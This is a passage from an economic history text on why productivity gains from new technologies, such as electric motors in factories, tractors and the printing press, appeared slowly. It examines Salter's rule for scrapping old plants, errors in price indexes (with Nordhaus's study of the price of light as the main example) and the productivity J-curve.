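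Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. This comparison does not control for lasting differences between mills, so better managers could explain part of the gap. Damron did not observe the mills' layouts. He inferred that reorganisation mattered, since extra spindles and horsepower explained little of the gain and he found no sign of better products or more night shifts.

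### When to scrap an old plant

The economist W. E. G. Salter explained in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) why a well-informed owner may keep an outdated plant. The money spent on building it is a sunk cost, which he cannot recover by closing it. He should therefore count only what it costs to run, such as wages, fuel and repairs. A new plant has running costs too, but he also has to find the capital to build it. He should replace the old plant only if:

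$$v_{\text{old}} > v_{\text{new}} + k$$

Here v is the running cost per unit of output, and k is the capital charge on the new plant, meaning interest and depreciation per unit. The rule ignores scrap value. Suppose the old plant costs 60 per unit to run, while a new one costs 40 to run and has a capital charge of 30. The new plant is the better technology, but its full cost is 70, so the owner keeps the old plant until the full cost of a new one falls below 60.

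An industry usually has plants of many ages. If five plants have running costs of 68, 64, 60, 56 and 52, and the full cost of a new plant starts at 70 and falls by 1 each year, the new plant's full cost matches the old plants' running costs after 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 years. Replacement is spread over sixteen years, even though every owner knows all the costs and makes no mistakes.

An owner who needs an additional plant, by contrast, has to pay a capital charge whichever type he builds. If another plant of the old type would also have a capital charge of 30, its full cost would be 90, so he would choose the new type at 70. Firms in the same industry can therefore sensibly build plants of the new type while keeping their old ones. The new technology spreads fastest where the industry is growing.

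North Carolina's cotton mills fit this pattern well. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, 117 used electricity, and three of the other 19 had bought existing factories. Among older mills, those that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than those that ran only on water. Water cost little once a mill had its wheel and dam, so by Salter's rule its owner had less reason to change. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

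### What sunk costs leave unexplained

David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Judging by Devine's figures, this is only part of the explanation. If manufacturers had kept all their direct-drive capacity from 1899 and used electricity for everything they added, motors would have made up 49% of capacity in 1909. The actual share was 25%, because more than half of the net increase over the decade was direct drive. Some of that increase probably went into extensions of factories that already had shafts, but sunk costs can't explain why manufacturers bought the rest.

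After 1909 direct drive stopped growing, and motors supplied all of the net increase. From then on, Salter's rule better explains why so much steam and water power remained.

One obstacle in the earlier years was the supply of electricity. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, so an owner who wanted motors often also had to buy a generating plant. In 1919 electric utilities supplied the power for 57%. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. Even so, Damron found that factories in North Carolina's other industries were more likely to use electricity only if they were within about 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

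Machine design was another obstacle. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models for separate motors. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but they ran at nearly constant speed, which did not suit machines that did many different jobs. This mattered less as manufacturers bought more specialised machines. These delays illustrate the complementarity that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, since motors became more useful as other people improved power stations and machine tools.

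Lack of capital may have mattered too. In 1915, North Carolina factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap shrinks to 3 points when Damron compares factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital. Small owners may have been unable to borrow, but larger factories could also spread the fixed cost of converting over more output.

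### Better old machines and better new ones

The old technology may also improve while the new one spreads. If the owner in the earlier example finds a way to run his old plant for 55 instead of 60, the full cost of a new plant has to fall by another 5 before he replaces it.

The standard example is the sailing ship. Steamships took over the shorter routes first, because the coal for a long voyage left them little room for cargo. Meanwhile, builders made sailing ships larger, gave them iron hulls and fitted equipment that let smaller crews handle them. Steam tonnage on the British register did not overtake sailing tonnage until the early 1880s.

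Some writers use the term "sailing ship effect" for improvements that a new rival provokes in an old technology. Sailing ships may be a poor example, because Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that much of their improvement came before steam was a serious competitor. The reason they improved doesn't matter for the speed of replacement, though, because steam had to beat a cheaper sailing ship either way.

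Expected improvements in the new technology can also delay its adoption. Suppose the old plant costs 60 a year to run and this year's new plant has a full cost of 58, made up of 40 in running costs and a capital charge of 18. Under Salter's rule, the owner should buy it. But if he knows that next year's model will have a full cost of 50, he can wait and pay 2 more this year, then 8 less in every later year, than if he buys now. Once he has bought this year's plant, he will not want to switch next year, because it will cost only 40 to run. Rapid progress also has the opposite effect, because it brings forward the date when a new plant's full cost falls below the old plant's running cost.

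### Learning how to organise the work

All these calculations assume that the owner knows how to use the new plant. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied French cotton spinning, where owners did not. Spinners had worked at home until machines like Arkwright's and Crompton's moved the work into mills. Mechanics across the country knew how the machines worked, but few people had experience of laying out a mill or managing its workers.

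Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, compared individual mills in 1806 and 1840. Productivity rose by 82% over this period, after the industry had already adopted the machines. Many mills were very unproductive in 1806. Few of these improved, and by 1840 most had closed and better mills had opened in their place.

Productivity also rose by 68% in metalworking and 33% in papermaking, so growth in cotton spinning was not exceptional. But metalworking and papermaking had used large workshops for centuries, and when new techniques arrived, good and bad plants improved together, unlike in cotton spinning. Juhász and colleagues attribute this difference to the need to reorganise cotton spinning from scratch.

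The paper's best evidence is the design of the mills. Early owners chose the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, whereas later mills were much more alike. Newer mills were also more productive in 1806, even after allowing for the age of their machines. If the main problem had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have had an advantage. Early mills near productive neighbours also did better, which suggests that owners copied one another. This pattern had disappeared by 1840.

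Neighbours seem to have influenced who adopted steam power in France as well. Le Chapelain and Wilke (2025), in *Spatial patterns of steam technology diffusion in nineteenth-century France*, found that firms were more likely to adopt steam engines if others nearby used them heavily, but distant users had no such effect. They accounted for geography and population, though neighbours may also have shared unrecorded advantages.

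Reorganisation can be slow even inside one rich and technically expert company. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the American telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had developed automatic switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and finished in the late 1970s. The operators' work was connected with almost every other part of the business, so the company had to change much more than its switchboards; customers, for example, needed telephones with dials. Automatic switching was also profitable only in large markets at first, and spread as the equipment improved and the smaller markets grew.

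Organisational problems and ordinary calculations of profit therefore both delayed AT&T, as they did factory electrification. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended his comparison between dynamos and computers against sceptics, partly by arguing that users of a general purpose technology need time to learn and to develop supporting inventions. This is the most persuasive part of the analogy, but the forty-year delay itself is a poor guide to other technologies because it depended on how long factory buildings lasted and how quickly utilities built power stations.

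### Did tractors spread slowly because of barriers?

The tractor took about half a century, from 1910 to 1960, to replace horses and mules on American farms. Economists often attribute slow adoption to frictions, such as ignorance or lack of credit, which stop people from buying a technology that would pay. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri challenged this explanation in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014). Their model reproduced the tractor's slow spread even though its farmers faced no frictions and chose whichever method was cheaper.

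In their account, tractors kept improving, so the early ones were much less attractive to buy than the later ones. Wages mattered even more. Farming with horses took more labour, so rising wages could make a tractor worth buying even if the tractor had not changed. Allen similarly thought high wages had made the early machines worthwhile in Britain.

A model that fits national totals shows that slow adoption alone is not evidence of a barrier. It does not show that every farmer could get a loan, and some surely could not. The same caution applies to electricity. Damron finds it puzzling that some mills did without a technology that raised productivity by 9%, but he had no figures for the cost of converting a mill. If conversion cost more than the gain was worth, the owners were right to keep their steam engines. The French mills are harder to explain without frictions, because many owners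 chose designs that later owners abandoned.

### Have the delays become shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They inferred each lag from how the technology's use grew after it arrived. The lags averaged 45 years but varied widely between countries and technologies.

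They found that newer technologies had arrived sooner after their invention than older ones. Selection may exaggerate this trend, since a recent invention appears in such data only once enough people use it, and one that will take sixty years to reach most countries would be missing. But older technologies took so long to arrive that selection is unlikely to explain the whole change.

After a technology arrives in a country, it still has to spread within it. Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), also measured how intensively countries used each technology after it arrived. Differences in arrival dates between rich and poor countries had narrowed over time, but differences in intensity had widened. On average, non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries.

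The two measures can also differ within a rich country. American manufacturers used electric motors within a year of Thomas Edison's first sales of electric power in 1882, so the adoption lag was very short. But the motors then took decades to spread from one factory to the next, and an earlier arrival would not have made old mills wear out any faster.

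## Do growth statistics miss what new technologies do?

Slow adoption is one reason national productivity rose so long after the great inventions. Productivity may also have risen earlier than the figures show, because statisticians failed to count much of what new technologies did for their users. If so, some of the evidence for gradual change would be measurement error.

Statisticians find real output much as Deane and Cole did for Britain, by dividing spending by a price index. The index averages the price changes of many goods and gives more weight to those on which people spend more. For small changes, the division is roughly a subtraction:

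$$\text{growth of real output} \approx \text{growth of spending} - \text{inflation}$$

If spending grows by 4% and the price index rises by 3%, real output appears to grow by 1%. If prices rose by only 2%, real output grew by 2%. Any overstatement of inflation therefore reduces measured growth by the same amount.

### How a price index goes wrong

New goods often enter price indexes late. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem*, cite work by the economist Jerry Hausman and others on video recorders and mobile phones. Statisticians added these to the American consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80%. Suppose a phone falls from $1,000 to $200 before it enters the index and from $200 to $100 afterwards. The index includes only the second fall, of 50%,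 although the price has fallen by 90% in total. Even an index that included the phone from its first day would miss the gain from its arrival, because there was no earlier price to compare with.

The other difficulty is measuring changes in quality. Statisticians try to allow for improvements, such as more powerful computers. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) cites a calculation that such adjustments lowered measured American consumer price inflation by 1.8 percentage points in 1995.

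But adjustment is hard when a better product from one firm drives another firm's product off the market. Statisticians then usually assume that the vanished product's price would have changed like the prices of the products that survived. Aghion and colleagues show what this can do. Suppose that 80% of products do not improve and their prices rise by 4%. Another 10% improve so much that their prices fall by 6% after allowing for quality, and the last 10% give way to rivals' products that are better by the same amount. True inflation is 2%. Statisticians who ignore the last group average the other two:

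$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 4\% + \tfrac{1}{9}\times(-6\%) \approx 2.9\%$$

If spending grows by 4%, they report real growth of 1.1% instead of 2%.

In 1996 a US Senate commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 points a year. Byrne and colleagues report that the commission attributed at least 0.5 points of this to new goods and unrecorded improvements in quality. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow later found a larger effect, while Charles Schultze and Christopher Mackie argued for a smaller one.

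### The price of light

The best-known attempt to measure such errors over a long period is a study of lighting by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1996). He chose lighting because people have always wanted the same thing from lamps, and the light a lamp gives off can be measured in a physical unit, the lumen. A traditional 60-watt bulb produces about 860 lumens. A source of one lumen that burns for an hour gives one lumen-hour.

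Leaving aside the cost of the lamp, the price of a lumen-hour is the price of energy divided by the number of lumen-hours each unit of energy yields. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A filament bulb of 1990 turned a kilowatt-hour into about 14,200 lumen-hours, so a thousand lumen-hours cost 0.7 cents. A compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced about 68,300, which cut the cost to 0.15 cents, but an index that followed the price of electricity would show no change.

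Nobody had recorded how brightly ancient lamps burned, so Nordhaus measured it himself. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the flickering light with a Minolta light meter. He then fitted a wick to a Roman oil lamp, filled it with sesame oil and measured that too. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists some of his results:

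| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Nordhaus also calculated how long people had to work to buy light. A thousand lumen-hours took 41 hours of work in Babylon, about five hours in 1800 and less than a second in 1992.

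Nordhaus then compared his series with a conventional price index of the things people bought to make light. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), the conventional price rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. When households switched from candles to gas or from gas to electricity, a conventional index tracked the price of the new fuel from then on but left out the saving from the switch. Nordhaus concluded that conventional methods had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or 3.6% to 3.9% a year over the 192 years.

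*Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate study of Britain, found a similar fall in the cost of light. Light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it did in 1800, and each person used 6,500 times as much. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on Nordhaus's lamps or on American prices.

### From light to all consumption

Lighting alone hardly affects total growth because people spend so little on it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate by Jeff Tsao and colleagues that the world has spent about 0.72% of its income on light for three centuries. With that weight, an error of 900- to 1,600-fold in the price of light adds up as follows:

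$$0.0072 \times \ln 900 \approx 0.049 \qquad 0.0072 \times \ln 1600 \approx 0.053$$

Correcting the price of light would therefore raise real income in 1992, relative to 1800, by only about 5%. Equitable Growth applied the same method to the period since Babylon and said better lighting had made people 90% richer, but its own figures give about 9%.

The importance of Nordhaus's study depends on whether light is typical of other goods. He sorted consumption into three groups. Some goods, such as food and furniture, had changed slowly. Others, such as housing and watches, had changed a great deal but were still recognisable. In the third group, which included lighting, refrigeration and computers, what people consumed was almost nothing like anything available in the early nineteenth century. He argued that price indexes had missed much of the improvement in the third group, and that the statistics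 therefore greatly understated how much richer people had become.

The total is very sensitive to the size of that group and the error assigned to it. If a third of spending had the same error as light, conventional figures would overstate inflation by about 1.2 points a year, and real income would have grown roughly ten times as much over 192 years as they show. If only a tenth of spending had that error, real income would have grown about twice as much as they show.

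Light is probably an extreme case. Few services have improved several hundredfold by any physical measure, and American statisticians now make large quality adjustments for those that have, such as computing. Many services also lack a unit like the lumen-hour. Nobody can say how many units of health or entertainment a household bought in 1800, so Nordhaus had to use judgement to extend his result to other services. His study gives strong evidence that statistics understate long-run growth, but it does not establish by how much.

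### When did the errors occur?

If statistics understate growth by the same amount every year, correcting them raises the growth rate throughout but doesn't change when growth accelerated. For example, if statisticians missed one percentage point a year both before and after 1800, growth of 0.5% followed by 1.5% becomes 1.5% followed by 2.5%, and the acceleration is still one point. Correcting the error would turn a gradual rise into a sudden one only if the error grew around the time of the supposed jump.

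The historical estimates for Britain have a similar problem. Broadberry and his co-authors built theirs from production data, and a count of yards of cloth misses improvements in the cloth just as a poor price index does. Many patentees of the period claimed to improve quality, but the unrecorded improvements would have to be large to close the gap between estimates of productivity growth. Crafts's higher estimate of TFP growth in the early nineteenth century is 0.38% a year, compared with Feinstein's 1.3%. If the goods with unrecorded improvements made up a tenth of output, their quality would have had to rise by 9% a year beyond what the figures allow, or about thirteenfold in thirty years, to account for the 0.9-point difference. Cotton cloth became much cheaper in this period, but its price already reflects that, and nobody has claimed that its quality rose thirteenfold.

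In a radio interview broadcast by WFDD, Nordhaus said that lighting had improved only very modestly from Babylonian times until about 1800, when the pace changed enormously. But in his efficiency figures, the step from the spermaceti candle to the early gas lamp makes up only 14% of the improvement between the candle and the fluorescent bulb, measured on a log scale. The remaining 86% came later, mostly with electricity. Correcting the statistics for light would therefore add more to growth after 1880 than during the industrial revolution.

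The same is probably true of steam. Crafts concluded that steam's effect came late, and he expected that including the gains missing from his accounts would strengthen this conclusion. To reverse it, unmeasured gains would need to have been about 0.4 percentage points a year larger in 1800–30 than in 1850–70. But the most obvious unmeasured benefit, the time railway passengers saved, did not begin on any significant scale until the 1830s.

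### The American slowdown after 2004

Economists have tested the argument most thoroughly on recent American data. Output per hour grew 2.8% a year in 1995–2004, but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015. Some suggested that growth had not really slowed, because the statistics missed smartphones, social networks and free online services. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if the earlier pace had continued. The statistics would have to be missing that much output for mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown.

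He found that productivity had slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and that it had slowed no more in those where more households had broadband. Most estimates of what the internet was worth to consumers, beyond what they paid, were below $150 billion a year. The largest, which counted the value of the time people spent online, implied a gain since 2004 of $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. If the computing and information industries had produced all of the missing output, their real value added would have grown almost fivefold in eleven years, whereas official figures show growth of 64%.

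Syverson also looked for signs that companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away. Such products would add to national income through wages but not to measured output through sales. Income did exceed output after 2004, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it came from profits, not wages.

Byrne and colleagues agreed that official figures had understated the fall in computer prices, but when they corrected the statistics, the measured slowdown in output per hour became slightly larger. The error had affected output more before 2004, when the United States made more of its own computers. They also argued that much of the value of Facebook or Google searches lies in how people use their free time. This benefit is real, but national output has never included the enjoyment of leisure, such as watching television or playing football with one's children.

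Aghion and colleagues looked for errors across the whole economy. They could not observe every product, so they used the employment of 'plants', which here include shops and restaurants as well as factories. If customers move to new plants, the new plants are presumably offering something better or cheaper. They estimated the growth that statisticians miss as:

$$\text{missing growth} = \frac{1}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}$$

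Here S is the market share of plants that operated in both years, and σ measures how readily customers switch between plants. If σ is 3 and the share of continuing plants falls by 1%, missing growth is about 0.5 points. If customers switch more readily and σ is 5, a smaller improvement would have attracted the same number of them, and missing growth is only 0.25 points. The results, in per cent a year, are:

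| Period | Measured productivity growth | Missing growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–95 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–13 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

The growth that statistics missed was substantial, averaging about half a percentage point a year, but it rose by only 0.17 points when measured growth fell by 1.70. Using payroll data instead of employment data puts the rise at 0.42 points, which would still explain only a quarter of the slowdown.

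Over 60% of the missing growth came from hotels, restaurants and shops, and almost none from manufacturing. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the spread of national chains to new places. Customers benefit from a new branch near home, but this is a different kind of gain from a better lamp. Aghion and colleagues also assumed that firms introduce new products by opening plants, an assumption that fits restaurants better than factories. Their method may therefore miss much of what new technology did in manufacturing.

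### The productivity J-curve

Another kind of error does change over time, at least in theory. When a firm adopts a general purpose technology, it also has to train workers, write software and, as owners of electrified factories did, reorganise its work. Spending on these tasks creates intangible capital, an asset with no physical form that will raise output for years. National accounts leave out much of this capital. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that this omission makes measured TFP growth too low at first and too high later.

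At first, the firm uses workers and machines to build intangible capital. Statisticians count these inputs but not the asset they produce, so productivity appears to fall. Later, the firm makes more goods with the help of its intangible capital. Statisticians count the goods but not the capital, and credit the extra output to TFP. Roughly, the error in measured TFP growth is:

$$\text{measured} - \text{true} \approx s_R\,g_R - s_U\,g_U$$

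Here s_U is uncounted investment as a share of output, and g_U is the growth rate of that investment. The stock of uncounted capital grows at g_R and earns a share s_R of output. Suppose that early on, uncounted investment is 2% of output and grows at 20% a year, while the stock earns 1% and grows at 10%. The error is 0.1 − 0.4 percentage points, so measured TFP growth is 0.3 points too low. Later, investment is 4% of output and grows at only 3%, while the stock earns 5% and grows at 8%. Measured TFP growth is then about 0.3 points too high. If investment and the stock both stop growing, the error disappears, even though firms still invest.

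For the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that allowing for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software would raise the level of TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The effect was stronger for software than for hardware. The working paper's revised abstract puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2017. This does little to explain the slowdown, because official figures also understated growth before 2004. The average yearly error was larger before 2004 than after, unless the 11.3% gap took more than about 34 years to build up. The gap was wider in 2017 than in 2004, so these two estimates show the first part of the J-curve, in which growth is understated, but not the later overstatement.

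The J-curve probably does not hide a surge in productivity growth during the British industrial revolution. For true TFP growth to have been 1.3% a year for thirty years, rather than the measured 0.38%, uncounted investment would have had to rise from nothing to about a quarter of true output. The investment that historians do count, in buildings, machines, ships and canals, was only around a tenth of national income. Mill owners surely spent time and money learning to run factories, but probably not more than twice what the whole country invested in those assets.

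### Can share prices reveal hidden capital?

Because firms rarely record intangible capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. The 2018 version of their paper explains the method with an equation for the value of a firm:

$$V = \sum_j \lambda_j K_j$$

K is the firm's stock of each kind of asset, such as buildings or computers, and λ is the market value associated with each dollar of that asset. If investors valued only the recorded assets and firms could install them at no extra cost, every λ would be 1. Suppose that, across many firms, an extra dollar of computers is associated with an extra three dollars of market value. One dollar is the value of the computer itself, and the other two represent the training, software and reorganisation that came with it, plus the cost of disrupting the business to install it.

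The method assumes that share prices are correct, and they can be badly wrong about new technology. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The companies did not lose three quarters of their software and skills, so a calculation based on prices from 2000 or 2002 alone would give a very misleading answer. Averaging over many years reduces this problem but does not help if investors are wrong for a long time.

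Monopoly would also raise the estimate. A firm with little competition can be worth far more than its recorded assets because investors expect high profits, even if it has no unrecorded assets. Syverson's finding that profits were unusually high after 2004 makes this a serious concern. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers and be worth more for other reasons, in which case the estimate would attribute the effect of good management to computers.

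Economists can estimate intangible investment without using share prices by adding up what firms spend on training, design, reorganisation and similar activities, though they have to guess how much of this spending has lasting value. Byrne and colleagues used a broader measure of this kind, which made the measured slowdown in TFP growth after 2004 slightly smaller, but their corrections for computer hardware and software made it slightly larger. With all these corrections, the slowdown was about 1.25 percentage points a year, a few hundredths of a point larger than in the official figures.

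## Did the printing press change economic life abruptly?

Johannes Gutenberg printed his first books in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Over the next fifty years, printers set up presses in more than 200 European cities, and the price of books fell by about two thirds. Many historians rank printing among the most revolutionary inventions, but economists have found no sign of its effect in estimates of national income.

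### What Gutenberg combined

Gutenberg's method combined metal type, oil-based ink, a press and paper. In the traditional account, he cut a letter in relief on a steel punch and hammered the punch into softer copper to make a hollow matrix. He then fitted the matrix into a hand mould and poured in molten metal. He could cast large quantities of identical type from one matrix. Printers arranged the type into pages, printed as many copies as they wanted, then took the pages apart and reused the type.

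Much of Gutenberg's method had precedents. Chinese printers had used carved wooden blocks since the Tang dynasty (618–907), Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans were casting metal type well before Gutenberg, though nobody has shown that he knew of their work. Europeans were printing from woodblocks by the fourteenth century and already had screw presses. Paper mills had reached Germany by the 1390s. Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that others were trying to develop printing in Avignon and Haarlem at about the same time as Gutenberg. If a macroinvention must have no clear precedent, the best candidate is the method of casting type rather than printing as a whole.

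Even that method may have been unfinished. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Adrienne Fairhall used a computer to compare the letters in a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456. They found hundreds of versions of each letter, where a single matrix should have produced nearly identical ones. Gutenberg may therefore have been casting only a few letters at a time. In his talk *Computational History In Action*, Agüera y Arcas concludes that Gutenberg was the first of several experimenters who worked out the modern method over decades. Worn type and uneven ink also make printed letters differ, so this conclusion depends on how well the analysis separated those effects from differences in how the letters were cast.

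Still, the method was good enough to print about 200 Bibles. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) estimates that a scribe who copied 3,000 words a day needed 136 days for one Bible. At 300 working days a year, one scribe would have needed about ninety years to make 200 copies. The capacity to produce books therefore changed suddenly, whether or not Gutenberg had perfected his type.

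### Books and prices before and after 1450

Book production was already growing before Gutenberg. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Their figures for the centuries around the invention, in millions of copies, are roughly:

| Period | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
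| 1201–1300 | 1.8 | – |
| 1301–1400 | 2.7 | – |
| 1401–1500 | 5.0 | 12.6 (from 1454) |
| 1501–50 | very few | 79 |
| 1551–1600 | very few | 138 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, part of a study of sudden jumps in technology, compares these figures with the earlier trend. Before printing, output doubled about every 104 years. Output in the fifteenth century was about 6.5 times that of the fourteenth, an increase that would have taken about 280 years at the old rate. Output in 1500 was therefore about 180 years ahead of trend.

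But the same calculation gives jumps of 161 years for the ninth century and 134 years for the twelfth, when scribes made every book by hand. Buringh and Van Zanden link much of the growth in manuscripts to monasteries, universities and towns. Printing stands out more for the faster growth that followed. The annual rate rose from about 0.7% to 1.6%, which cut the doubling time to 43 years.

Both halves of the series are rough estimates. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts from those that survive, with large corrections for losses. For printed books, they multiplied the number of editions by an assumed print run. The British Library's catalogue lists 27,873 printed works from before 1501, so a total of 12.6 million copies implies an average run of about 450. If the true average was 300, printers made only about 8 million books, which would still exceed the number of manuscripts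 from the whole century.

Book prices also fell quickly. In Dutch data, they fell by two thirds in real terms between 1450 and 1500, or about 2.2% a year. Over the next three centuries they only halved, falling about 0.2% a year. In England, real book prices fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530.

It is harder to say how far this departed from the earlier trend. Clark found only 32 English book prices from before 1450, for manuscripts of very different size and quality. These prices suggest an earlier large fall around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. AI Impacts concludes that printing broke the trend if we measure it from after paper arrived, but may not have if we include the earlier fall.

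### Why national income hardly changed

The reason is the same as for lighting: people spent very little on books. If a good takes a share s of spending, and its share stays the same as its price falls from p₀ to p₁, the gain in real income is approximately:

$$\text{gain} \approx s \ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

For a good that takes 0.1% of spending and becomes ten times cheaper, this is 0.001 × 2.3, or about 0.2%.

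The share need not stay constant. According to Baselight's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*, a description of their data, Buringh and Van Zanden assumed that a 1% fall in price raised book purchases by 1.4%. Spending on books would then have risen as they got cheaper, and the gain from the same tenfold fall would be:

$$0.001 \int_{0.1}^{1} p^{-1.4}\,dp \approx 0.0038$$

This is almost 0.4%, which is still tiny for a change that took decades.

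Using English figures, Clark measured productivity in book production by comparing a craftsman's wage with the price of a standard book. Productivity grew by 2.6% a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, about as fast as in cotton textiles during the industrial revolution. But books made up only 0.02% of English national income in the first decade of the sixteenth century and 0.11% in the 1550s. Even at the higher share, printing added only about 0.003 percentage points a year to the efficiency of the whole economy. Cotton, which made up 6% of national income, added 0.18 points a year between the 1760s and the 1860s.

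The figure of 2.6% may be too high, since a 75% fall in price over eighty years is only about 1.7% a year, but a lower figure would make the effect on the economy even smaller. The national estimates also could not show a gain of a few tenths of a per cent, because they vary by far more than that. Clark estimates that the efficiency of the English economy rose from 55% of its 1860s level around 1300 to 88% around 1450, for reasons he calls mysterious.

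The result also depends on whose spending we consider. Clark calculated how real wages would have changed for people with the tastes of a modern middle-class consumer, who would spend more on books, glass, spices and other goods that had become cheaper. Their real wages would have risen almost two and a half times between about 1300 and the mid-seventeenth century, while those of farm workers rose by only a third. He had to assume that professional people's pay kept pace with farm wages, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a scholar could have gained a great deal from a fall in book prices that farm workers hardly noticed.

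Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, takes a similar view of printing, though he notes that it put scribes out of work.

These calculations leave out spillovers, such as the gain to a merchant's partners when he learned bookkeeping from a manual, or an invention somebody made after reading about earlier ones. Dittmar objected that economists had called printing unimportant without trying to measure these spillovers.

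### Cities with and without presses

Few records of city incomes exist for this period, so Dittmar looked for the spillovers in the growth of city populations. More people died in towns than were born there, so a growing town had to attract migrants, and people moved to towns that offered good wages. He combined lists of the cities that had a press by 1500 with estimates of city populations at hundred-year intervals.

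Cities with early presses grew by about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities without them. The gap is almost the same, at 0.19 in logarithms or about 21%, after allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities, capital cities and local institutions. The printing cities had no clear advantage between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect. Since 135 of the 495 cities compared had presses, printing accounts for 18% of average city growth in the sixteenth century by Dittmar's estimate.

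The advantage varied widely between countries, however. Before allowing for other influences, it was 51 points in Spain but only 4 in Germany and 2 in Italy, which together had 61 of the printing cities. In the Netherlands, printing cities grew more slowly than other cities.

Printers may also have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects a city's growth only by changing its chance of getting a press. Type metal was a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony whose recipe was a trade secret. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg and his partners, or from their former apprentices, and they spread outwards from Mainz. No known manual explained how to cast type until 1540.

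The calculation divides the effect of distance on growth by its effect on the chance of having a press:

$$\text{effect of a press} = \frac{-0.03}{-0.06} = 0.5$$

Dittmar gets 0.58 with unrounded figures, which means a press made a city about 78% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. On this estimate, printing accounts for 68% of city growth.

### Problems with the instrument

The estimate of 0.58 has a standard error of 0.29, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 1.15, so the effect could be anywhere from close to zero to a tripling of a city's size. Dittmar allowed for similarities between cities in the same country, but with only about fifteen countries, even this wide interval is probably too narrow.

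Distance from Mainz is a valid instrument only if nothing other than printing made nearby cities grow faster. Dittmar finds a significant link between distance and growth in 1500–1600 but not in 1400–1500. However, the estimated effect was larger in the earlier century (−0.05, compared with −0.03), and was not significant only because it was less precise. The data therefore can't rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster before printing, though an earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within countries, found the opposite tendency.

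He also repeated the calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg. He found no significant effect for any of them, and takes this as support for the special role of Mainz. Some of the results are extreme, such as −14 for Paris. Dividing by a number close to zero produces results like this, so distance from Paris probably had little to do with which cities got a press. In that case, the comparison confirms that printing spread from Mainz but provides little evidence about whether being near Mainz helped cities in other ways.

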